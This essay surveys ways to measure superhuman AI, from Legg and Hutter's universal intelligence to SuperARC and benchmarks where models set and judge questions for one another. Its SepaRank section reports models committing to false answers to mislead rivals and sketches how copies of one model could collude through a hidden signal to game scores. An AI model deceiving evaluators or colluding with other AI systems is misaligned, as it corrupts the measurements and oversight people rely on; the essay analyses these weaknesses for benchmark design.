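In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale with no human reference point. They defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to what a system does. At each step the system chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the system guesses how many will land heads. "One" is the best guess if the coins are fair, but a system that detects a bias could get more reward by changing its guess.

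The universal intelligence of a system is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every μ in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the system that takes the test.
- μ is an environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
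- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the final score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the system earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the shortest program for this is 3 bits long. The second is chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Real programs would be longer, but these figures keep the arithmetic simple. The weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024.

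Now take a simple learning program that earns 0.8 in the alternating game and nothing at chess, and the chess computer Deep Blue, which earns nothing in the alternating game and 0.9 at chess:

Υ(simple learner) = 0.8/8 + 0/1,024 = 0.1

Υ(Deep Blue) = 0/8 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.0009

The simple learner scores more than 100 times as much. *Universal Intelligence* gives a similar ranking over the full set of environments, placing Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue ranks lower because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern outside chess.

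Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, which hardly anyone would predict. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects this preference for simplicity as a reason for the weights. The objection matters for measurement because a system could score highly in simple environments without being good at running a hospital.

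AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. The scale extends from agents that act at random to a perfect one, with people at an unknown point in between.

### Why nobody can calculate the score exactly

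To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever stops. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore attributes this difficulty to the halting problem. The tester would also have to try infinitely many environments.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly, and approximates it by testing them on a random sample of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests another approximation, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, whether or not their programs are short.

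Even an exact score might be a poor way to compare very able systems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the few below that level determine nearly the whole score. The cut-off may not be exactly 100, but there must be one because the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1. Two systems that had both mastered the simpler environments would have almost the same score. If one of them then improved greatly in a single environment of 60 bits, its score would rise by less than a billionth of a billionth. The ceiling effect could therefore hide most differences between systems above the human level, even though the scale extends past it.

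### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A few bits are enough to describe chess in a language with a built-in command for it, but a language without one needs the full rules. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires a "reference machine", which fixes the language.

*Universal Intelligence* treats the choice of machine as fairly harmless, because switching machines changes any program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are powers of 2, so a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

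In the example with two environments, suppose chess takes 2 bits to describe on a different machine and the alternating game takes 12. Deep Blue then scores 0.9/4, or about 0.23, and the simple learner scores 0.8/4,096, or about 0.0002. This reverses their ranking, although neither system has changed.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a tester could let almost any single environment decide the result by choosing the right reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. They imagine an environment that stops giving rewards as soon as the agent departs from the chosen behaviour, and a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Similarly, a version of AIXI built for one machine can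 score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. A tester could insist on a machine whose programs translate easily into some ordinary language, but would then have to choose the language.

In practice, no sensible tester would choose a machine that gives a very high score for doing nothing. If one system outscored another by a wide margin in several common programming languages, the choice of language would be unlikely to explain the gap. A narrow lead in only one language would be very weak evidence of greater intelligence.

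### SuperARC's link between compression and prediction

A more recent test, *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026), uses some of the same mathematics and includes scores for real chatbots. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues ask a model to find a short formula or program that reproduces a sequence. They think this measures understanding because the program has to capture the rule behind the sequence. The same program can then predict what comes next.

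Prediction and compression are closely related because the more probable a predictor rated an outcome, the fewer bits a computer needs to record it. If a predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to each bit that comes next, recording each one takes −log₂(0.9), or about 0.152 bits, so a sequence of 1,000 bits shrinks to about 152.

Ordinary compression software mostly looks for repetition and uneven symbol frequencies. It finds almost no pattern in the digits of π, which appear random, although a short program can generate any number of them. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want to test the ability to find such programs.

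The senior author, Hector Zenil, sees the history of science as a history of compression. He told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that astronomers began with long lists of planetary positions, then found much shorter models that gave the same positions.

### Estimating how complex a sequence is

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence, so SuperARC uses two approximations. For very short sequences, a computer runs a huge number of tiny programs and counts how often each output appears. Simple outputs appear more often because more programs produce them. If a sequence makes up 1 in 1,024 of the outputs, its estimated complexity is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. The programs are so small that the longest running time of any that stop is already known, which avoids the halting problem.

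For longer sequences, the computer cuts the sequence into blocks and adds up

complexity = Σ (complexity of the block + log₂ of the number of times it appears)

where each different block counts once. A block with a complexity of 10 bits that appears eight times contributes 10 + 3 = 13 bits, instead of 80.

This method can miss patterns that cross from one block to the next, and different block sizes may rank the same sequences differently. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept both limitations but argue that the models fail mainly on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate. However, the choice of machine also matters most for short sequences, because a 20-bit difference between two languages can be larger than the sequence itself.

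### SuperARC's tasks and scores

In one of several experiments, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had three forecasting models predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple underlying structure, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, while the others barely reached 50%, no better than guessing. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to reproduce sequences of whole numbers. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

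The main ranking comes from 100 short binary sequences. Each model had to give a formula for each one, and the researchers sorted the answers into four types. For 0101010101, a real formula might repeat "01" five times. An "ordinal" answer would list the positions of the 1s, and a "print" answer would copy out the sequence. Anything that produced the wrong sequence was incorrect. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

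where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real formulas, ordinal answers and print answers, and each δ measures how well that type of answer compressed the sequences, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Real formulas | Ordinal | Print | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
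| ChatGPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models, including most of the newest, got every sequence wrong. The researchers, whose own method scored 1.000, conclude that language models are far from superintelligence, and that new versions can get worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around people.

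### Why the scores are hard to interpret

A candidate that copied out every sequence would have beaten ChatGPT-5.2. ChatGPT-5.2 could presumably copy a short string of 0s and 1s, so it may have tried to find clever formulas and made mistakes, or misunderstood what the researchers wanted, as they kept the instructions as simple as possible to avoid giving hints. Resampling the sequences barely changed the scores, so an unlucky choice of sequences probably doesn't explain the result, but the test could still be measuring the wrong thing consistently.

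The formula also gives odd results in the middle of the table. Claude 3.5 found real formulas for six sequences and Claude 3.7 found none, but they have the same score because Claude 3.7 listed the positions of the 1s so often. And if a sequence is truly random, the shortest possible program just copies it out, which can earn at most 1% of the credit.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues explain that their method would achieve the perfect score "by design" rather than by winning a contest, because it works by finding short programs for sequences and also supplies the estimates of complexity. They treat the method as an example of superintelligence in abstraction and prediction. By that standard, a superintelligence has existed for years, although it can't hold a conversation or design a bridge.

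Models scored much higher when the sequences contained whole numbers instead of only 0s and 1s. The researchers attributed this to memory, since a model may have seen the prime numbers thousands of times, and left the whole-number sequences out of the ranking. That is a reasonable precaution, but it removes the questions on which the models did best, and mathematicians also rely on memory when they recognise the primes.

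Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report no human scores on the main test, which is the paper's most serious gap for judging superhuman ability. They don't necessarily expect people to do well on it. ChatGPT-4.5 would already be superhuman on this scale if a typical person scored 0.01, but far behind if that score were 0.5.

### Do short programs show superior intelligence?

People admire great scientists partly for finding short rules that explain masses of data. If a machine could find such a rule for data that no one had been able to explain, that would be good evidence of superior ability in science, but weaker evidence of superintelligence in Bostrom's broader sense. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC with no common sense or social intelligence.

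Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to test machines by how far they could compress English text. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character, while people could predict text well enough to need about 1, so a machine that needed only 0.5 would be ahead of people by a definite amount. But it wasn't clear that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence.

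They also criticised tests based on fixed sequences because the candidate only watches, whereas in the real world an agent's actions change what happens next. SuperARC's main test has the same limitation, but universal intelligence requires the system to act.

Zenil also sets an unusually high standard. He told Nautilus that a superintelligence would have to be "superhuman and flawless". A machine could greatly exceed people at nearly everything and still make mistakes, so it could meet Bostrom's definition and fail Zenil's.

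### SuperARC's verdict and newer results

When the first version of SuperARC appeared, King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported no clear breakthrough towards general intelligence or superintelligence. In the same article, Gary Marcus said that language models "are not moving towards real intelligence".

That was in April 2025. By the end of November 2026, AI had disproved the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures and, with Alpöge's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Jacobian counterexample is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can only recombine what they have seen before.

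The published scores don't include Fable 5, which found the counterexample, or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models might still do badly on short binary sequences, but that would be better evidence that the test misses something important than that the models can't find new ideas.

Zenil has partly changed his mind. In June 2026 he told Nautilus that AI systems had recently solved old mathematical problems very creatively, and that the supporters of deep learning were more right than he had believed. He added that these systems were no longer just language models, because developers had connected them to software that follows explicit logical rules, as he had long recommended.

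He may be right about why the systems improved. But someone who wants to know whether machines have surpassed people has to test the whole system, because a low score for a language model without its tools can't settle that question.

### Levels based on the world's population

A different approach keeps people as the reference but rates questions instead of candidates. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a question as

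*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that a single person in a million can answer is at level 6. A system's level then depends on how hard a question it can handle, as with Burden's mazes.

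Romero and colleagues want separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, rather than one scale for all intelligence. An earlier project, ADeLe, described what a question at each level demands, and a language model uses these descriptions to rate each question from 0 to 5.

The human data come from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. None of the groups studied represents humanity as a whole. For example, the international PISA tests cover 15-year-olds who are still at school. In one question, students had to work out how fast a man walks if each pace is 0.8 metres, using a formula that connects his steps per minute to the length of his pace. Only 19% got it right.

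The researchers give a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students. They ask it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. If the model answers 8%, the question's level rises from 0.7 to 1.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that "human level" on this scale is easier to reach than the level of a healthy, educated adult, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia.

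### How accurate the estimates are

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the results of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked the models to predict the results of everyone who took the test.

On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the models' predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone would do as well as the smaller group gave a larger average error of 6.8 points.

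On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models helped much less, if at all. Their average errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the simple assumption. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true results, while the simple assumption gave 0.83. The researchers may have averaged the two sets of figures slightly differently, but there is little sign that the models improved on this very crude guess.

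The TIMSS predictions also depended heavily on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in an estimate for the whole world, because most people live outside the West.

### Calibrating the scales

One step up should mean the same thing on every scale. To check this, Romero and colleagues compared the levels from the written descriptions with the estimated share of people who would succeed. If the average difficulty rises by *m* per level, the base for that scale is 10^*m*. For attention, *m* is 1.24, so the base is about 17, which means each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by about 17.

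The last column of the table extends each trend to the point where only one person in 8 billion would succeed. The researchers don't extend their scales that far, but anyone measuring superhuman ability would have to.

| Scale | Base | Level that one person in 8 billion would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | about 7 |
| Attention | 17 | about 8 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 13 |
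| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 40 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | over 80 |

The descriptions stop at level 5, so nobody knows what a level-40 question in quantitative reasoning would be like. The low base probably reflects a shortage of very hard questions in the data, rather than an ability whose limit people rarely reach. Romero and colleagues suggest adding harder questions at the top of such scales. For understanding other minds, questions at higher levels turned out to be easier, probably because there were so few of them.

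### Questions that no person can answer

If nobody succeeds, *p* is 0 and the formula gives an infinite level, but a tester can still work out a minimum. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen people can answer a question, the share of all people who can is probably below 1 in 1,000, which puts the question above level 3 on a base-10 scale. If nobody alive can answer it, the level is above 9.9, but the formula can't show how far above.

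Past that point, only the written descriptions can separate harder questions from easier ones. Romero and colleagues compare their approach to measuring in horsepower, a unit that was based on horses but now applies to machines no horse could match. Horsepower works because engineers can measure force and speed without a horse. They can also check that two identical engines do twice the work of one, but nobody knows how to combine two hard questions into one that is twice as hard.

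The volume scale comes closest to extending past the human range, because it rates a task by how long a competent person would need to do it. It can include a task that would take one person 1,000 years, even though nobody could finish that task alone. But someone would have to estimate the 1,000 years and couldn't check the estimate by timing a person.

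## Tests in which AI systems examine one another

If people run out of questions that are hard enough, a machine that surpasses them could write its own. *Measuring ASI*, a blog essay from February 2026, proposes turning the exam round. People test children and animals, so a machine far smarter than people ought to be able to test us. The essay would call an AI superintelligent if it could write a test that meets three requirements:

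- People can't answer the questions, even if they are experts with search engines, spreadsheets and other AI models.
- People can easily verify the answers once they see them.
- The AI has the correct answers.

The proposal relies on verification asymmetry, since people only have to check answers that they couldn't find themselves. In the essay's example, the AI would pose a conjecture that nobody has proved and supply a proof.

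### A hard question from an unintelligent examiner

Suppose a program picks the primes 101 and 113, multiplies them, and displays the product, 11,413. People then have to find the two primes. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, so if the primes had 300 digits each, nobody could find them, though anyone with a computer could check a proposed answer.

A few lines of code could therefore meet all three requirements, although the program is no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. The question is hard only because the program had the answer before it generated the question. The same private-information problem makes it unfair for an examiner to ask, "What number am I thinking of?"

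For the essay, two AI models were asked to write such an exam, and both used planted answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence whose initials spelled most of Alan Turing's remark "Machines take me by surprise" and whose letters were worth 204 points in Scrabble. People had to find the sentence, but a great many sentences would fit. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule. The rule it then gave failed on the first word, "anchor", and the model wrote that it couldn't be trusted as its own answer key.

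The author then added a fourth requirement, that the AI be able to solve its own test without the answers. One reader similarly suggested that a different AI or a fresh copy of the same one should be able to solve it. This works against the trick with primes, because a fresh copy that saw only the 600-digit product would be no more able to factor it than anyone else.

Another reader suggested asking an AI to factor a large number of the kind used in cryptography. If somebody else chose the number, the AI wouldn't already know the factors. Success would be remarkable and easy to verify, but it might come from a single mathematical shortcut. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, and solving one problem can't establish that or show how far ahead the AI is.

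Open conjectures are another source of questions without planted answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in August 2026 in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each. It then spent nearly three weeks on them. A solution counted only if a separate copy of the model accepted it, and the proofs were later translated into Lean. Such a test is much better evidence than a factoring puzzle, but the model left out the famous problems and picked ones it expected to suit it. Half of its choices were little known, so few people may have tried to solve those.

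### Mathematical duels

Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians used to examine one another in public. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

Fior's teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had told him a secret method for solving one kind of cubic equation, and all the problems Fior set were of that kind. If Tartaglia hadn't worked out the method for himself in time, Fior would have looked like the better mathematician.

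Henniger and Poesia (2026) hold similar duels between AI models in *The Token Games*. Each puzzle is a short program that takes a proposed solution and returns "true" or "false". The model that writes the puzzle must also supply a solution, and if that solution fails, its opponent gets the point. If it works, the writer gets the point unless the opponent also solves the puzzle, in which case the round is a draw. Running the program checks each solution, so nobody has to judge the answers.

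The tournament had 18 models and 918 duels, and cost about $2,400. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles and 0.69 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from experts. But the rules allow a puzzle that returns "true" for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Checking the author's solution eliminates impossible puzzles, but not puzzles built around an answer the author chose in advance, so a model could do well as an author either by reasoning or by hiding such an answer.

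In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve the problems the other models wrote. About 39% of the valid problems didn't help to tell the solvers apart, because every model except the author solved them. A few strong problem-writers produced a disproportionate share of the harder problems. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the remaining models. Unlike a fixed exam, a contest like this can get harder as its entrants improve.

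GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because its problems were the hardest. GPT-5.4 was also the verifier, which threw out invalid problems and chose the correct answer when the solvers disagreed. It therefore helped judge a test it was also taking, which would be unusual in an exam for people, but Xu and colleagues also examined how much the choice of verifier mattered.

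### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

Many answers are too long for people to check and too informal for a computer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual ways of testing AI no longer measure progress. It begins when at least one of these conditions holds:

- People can't reliably write questions at the limit of what models can do.
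- People can't verify the correct answers, even if a model supplies them.
- People can't evaluate whole answers.
- People can't tell a hard question from a vague or impossible one, so their labels of difficulty mean little.

The first three conditions are failures at the examiner's three jobs. In the proposed solution, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, models do most of the work and people judge only whether a specific alleged error is real.

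Suppose a long proof depends on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. Few people could check the whole proof, and the claim looks plausible because it is true for every *n* from 0 to 39. But if a critic points out that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, anyone can confirm that the claim is false without reading the rest of the proof.

A match between two models, A and B, goes like this:

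1. A writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model may attack them. If a single attack succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. B answers the question without seeing A's answer.
4. A either accepts B's answer or alleges a specific error, and the two can debate the allegation for up to five turns each.
5. The remaining models vote on whether the allegation is right. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise people decide.

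B wins if A accepts the answer or the allegation fails. A wins if B gives no answer, if the allegation succeeds, or if A shows that B left out too much for anyone to check the answer with reasonable effort.

The admission stage removes questions with no answer, but it doesn't solve the private-information problem. A model could ask for the factors of a 600-digit number and supply them as the answer. No honest attack would succeed, because the question is clear and the answer is right, but every other model would fail to find the factors.

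### How the ratings work

The chance that B wins is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

where

- β is B's strength at answering questions.
- α is A's strength at writing questions and finding errors in the answers.
- δ is how much harder this question is than A's questions usually are.

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a question in place of one of the players. If β is 2 and α and δ are both 0.5, then β − α − δ is 1, and B has a 73% chance of winning. A weaker model with a β of 0 would have a 27% chance.

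Suppose B's answer contains the false claim about primes, A gives the counterexample, and the judges uphold it. B loses a match it should probably have won, so its estimated β falls, while the estimates of α and δ rise. If every other model also lost on this question, the calculation would attribute B's loss mostly to the question, and B's rating would hardly change. If the others all won, the loss would lower B's rating more.

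That limits the damage from a factoring question. Since every answerer fails it, the question gets a very high difficulty and has little effect on their ranking. It does inflate its author's α, but Marro and colleagues warn against treating α as a general ability.

One number covers both writing questions and finding errors because the results can't separate the two. If A doesn't show that B's answer is wrong, the question may have been easy or A may have missed a mistake. This is also a weakness in β, since a model's rating can rise when nobody notices its errors.

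### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models. The oldest was GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and the four newest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, all from late 2025. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the other models' questions. The four newest produced a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 8. A total of 1,897 matches counted towards the ratings, and the answerers won about 65% of them.

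The ratings were consistent. The researchers calculated them from four fifths of the questions and used them to correctly predict 92% of the results on the remaining fifth. Always predicting a win for the answerer would have been right about 65% of the time.

They also compared the ratings with scores on three competitions set by people and found rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. These results are good evidence that the method can tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but weak evidence that it can rank the best models correctly. On one of the competitions, AIME 2025, the four strong models scored from 89% to 96% and the four weak ones from 6% to 20%. A method that put the strong group above the weak group, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.76.

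The questions also weren't beyond human comprehension. Claude's published example is a question about where a particular curve crosses itself or has a sharp point, and what its "genus" is, a number that describes its overall shape. A good graduate student could answer it. The experiment therefore tried out a procedure for the post-comprehension regime on questions humans could still understand, as any experiment with a human check probably must.

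### Can weak judges rule on strong models?

Marro and colleagues couldn't test people against superhuman systems, so they used weak models as stand-ins for people. When each of the eight models in turn replaced the human judges, the rank correlation between the new ranking of answerers and the original ranged from 0.98 to 1. On the project's website, they informally conclude that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2 correctly, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

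But the human judges had very little influence on the original ranking. The models alleged errors in about 620 answers. Panels of models unanimously upheld 566 of these allegations and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. Those 44 cases were about 2% of the rated matches, so replacing the people who decided them could hardly have changed the ranking, even if the replacement had decided at random.

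Another result seems to support the use of weak judges more directly. Marro and colleagues, using the stronger GPT-5.4 as the standard, found that GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly but judged 95.3% of critiques correctly. They conclude that catching an error is much easier than avoiding one.

That is probably true, but this figure doesn't establish it. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of errors that were caught. GPT-3.5's score is 0.976, which is what 95.3% agreement would produce if practically all the agreements were about real errors. A judge that upheld every allegation would do well on such a sample. To find out whether GPT-3.5 is a good judge, a tester would need to give it many false allegations too.

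One published case suggests that GPT-3.5 would struggle as a judge. A model had used the wrong name for a mathematical quantity and admitted the mistake in the debate. GPT-3.5 explained that the critic was right, then voted for the model that had made the mistake. A human mathematician would be unlikely to do that, so tests with GPT-3.5 may understate how well people would judge. They may also overstate it, because GPT-5.2 wasn't trying to deceive its judges with errors they couldn't see.

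### Earning credit by dividing the other models

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to test models without a judge, an approach they call "adversarial psychometrics". Models earn credit for posing public questions that distinguish between other models, and for answering such questions well.

In their version, SepaRank, a model asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer in advance. Five other models each give a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The author's reward depends on how much the five disagree:

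reward = 4 × the average of (*p* − *m*)²

where *p* is each model's probability and *m* is the average of the five. Multiplying by 4 keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Each of the five models receives a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A model that always says 50% has a penalty of 0.25 every time, and a model that is certain and wrong has a penalty of 1.

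| Kind of question | The five probabilities | Author's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Nobody can know the answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Three know and two are unsure | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Three know and two are confidently wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.96 |

The second row shows how Han and colleagues deal with private information. Suppose a model multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and writes a question about whether the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The other models can't determine the answer, so sensible ones will all give a probability of about 50%, and the model that wrote the question gets nothing. The same question would have won it a point in a duel with one opponent.

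This depends on the other models not being overconfident. If four give 50% and an overconfident one gives 90%, the author earns about 0.1. Overconfidence was common among the weaker models in the experiment. GPT-4o mini had an average penalty of 0.388, so it would have done better by giving 50% for every question.

The defence also seriously limits the test's ability to measure superintelligence. If one model truly understands something that no other model does and asks about it, the others will all answer 50%, and the model that asked will get no credit, just as it would get none for a secret prime. It can get credit only for questions that some of the weaker models can answer.

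The scoring also hides a large lead. In each round, Han and colleagues express every model's results as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Among 11 models, no model can score more than about 3 standard deviations above the average, however much better it is than the rest. The method can therefore rank a superintelligence first without measuring how far ahead it is.

### Programs, trivia and false answers

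Han and colleagues ran SepaRank with 11 models, set to use as little reasoning as possible to save money. In the checkable version, one model wrote a short program that returned 0 or 1 and committed to an answer, which the other models had to predict. GPT-5.5 finished with 12.9 points, GPT-5.4 with 9.7 and Qwen3.7-Max with 3.3, while GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9.

In the open-ended version, the models could ask anything in ordinary language. The same two models led, but the gap between them was too small to be reliable. The scores in the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.93, and SepaRank results had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks. As in Marro's experiment, the wide range of models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, makes a high correlation easier to get.

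A person with an internet connection could easily have answered many of the open-ended questions. One asked whether France has a land border with Brazil, which it does, in French Guiana. Others had no ordinary answer, such as one that asked whether the reader's own player name was on a list. So the experiment shows that models can disagree about open-ended questions, but not that they can examine one another on an economic plan or a theory of physics.

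Removing the judge also let authors commit to false answers. In one game, a model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". The penalty depends on the committed answer, so a model that gave the true answer with full confidence would get the worst possible score. The other models could see the earlier rounds, and some learned to predict what the author would claim instead of what was true.

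In the checkable version, the researchers could run each program to check the committed answer. These answers were right 87% of the time, but wrong ones earned 2.4 times as much reward on average. GPT-5.5, the winner, committed to a false answer 41% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was third-best at predicting answers but finished fifth overall, largely because 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which told the other models what the code did.

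Deceiving rivals and anticipating their deceptions takes a kind of intelligence, but an exam in which Opus 4.8 loses marks for writing clear code measures skill at this particular game as well as reasoning. Han and colleagues could score answers in the checkable version against what each program actually returns, at least when ranking the models as solvers. That would remove the benefit of predicting false answers, but no similar correction exists for questions that nobody can check.

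Models also copied successful questions. In the open-ended version, repeats rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. A model can earn points by copying a question without the insight that made the original successful.

### Errors that every model misses

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 classified 160 of the 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, as contradictory. The rate was at least 14.5% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models.

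Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that errors become rarer as critics improve. It could also mean that strong models make the same errors. Two models that give the same wrong answer don't contradict each other, so this check would miss the error. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a mistake in a popular textbook could mislead all of them.

The procedure protects least against such mistakes when the models are most confident. People rule on an allegation only if the judges disagree, so they never see an error that all the judges share. Worse, if the best model gave a correct but unfamiliar answer and all the judges wrongly rejected it, that model would lose the match without any person looking at the answer. Sending people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, and of the answers that critics had accepted, would give some idea of how often this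 happens.

The rule against answers that nobody can check creates a similar risk. It is reasonable for ordinary mathematics, but it could count against a system whose best work takes people years to follow. If the judges had to read Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without Lean, the proof would almost certainly lose.

Models might also collude. Suppose three copies of one model enter SepaRank under different names, and all follow the rule that a question with an even number of words has the answer "yes". One copy asks about a secret prime, using an even number of words. The other two copies say 100%, and three outsiders say 50%. The copy that asked the question earns 0.24, the same as if three models had known the answer and two had been unsure. The other two copies receive no penalty, and the outsiders each receive a penalty of 0.25.

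Neither experiment found such a scheme, and organisers can make one harder to carry out by rewording questions, hiding names and limiting each developer to one entry. Marro and colleagues hid the models' identities when they tested each model as a replacement for the human judges. But three of their eight models came from OpenAI, and similar models might favour each other's style of answer without having agreed to.

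### Adding people to the contest

Even a perfect ranking of machines wouldn't show that any of them surpasses people. Eleven systems could all be worse than a competent mathematician, or all far better, and their ranking could be the same. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that comparing models with people requires a test that both can take.

The simplest way to add people is to let them answer the models' questions under the same rules. If a team of mathematicians had a β of 1 and a model had a β of 3, the team would have a 50% chance of success on a question where α + δ is 1, and the model would have an 88% chance. As with chess ratings, the difference in β would measure the model's lead in terms of results, unless the team failed every question.

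People should also write questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) measures how far a question favours people by subtracting a typical computer's chance of answering it correctly from a skilled person's. If the person has an 80% chance and the computer has a 30% chance, the margin is 50 points. Questions with a large positive margin would reveal gaps in a machine's abilities that contests among similar machines would miss. A large negative margin would be evidence that the machine is better at that kind of question.

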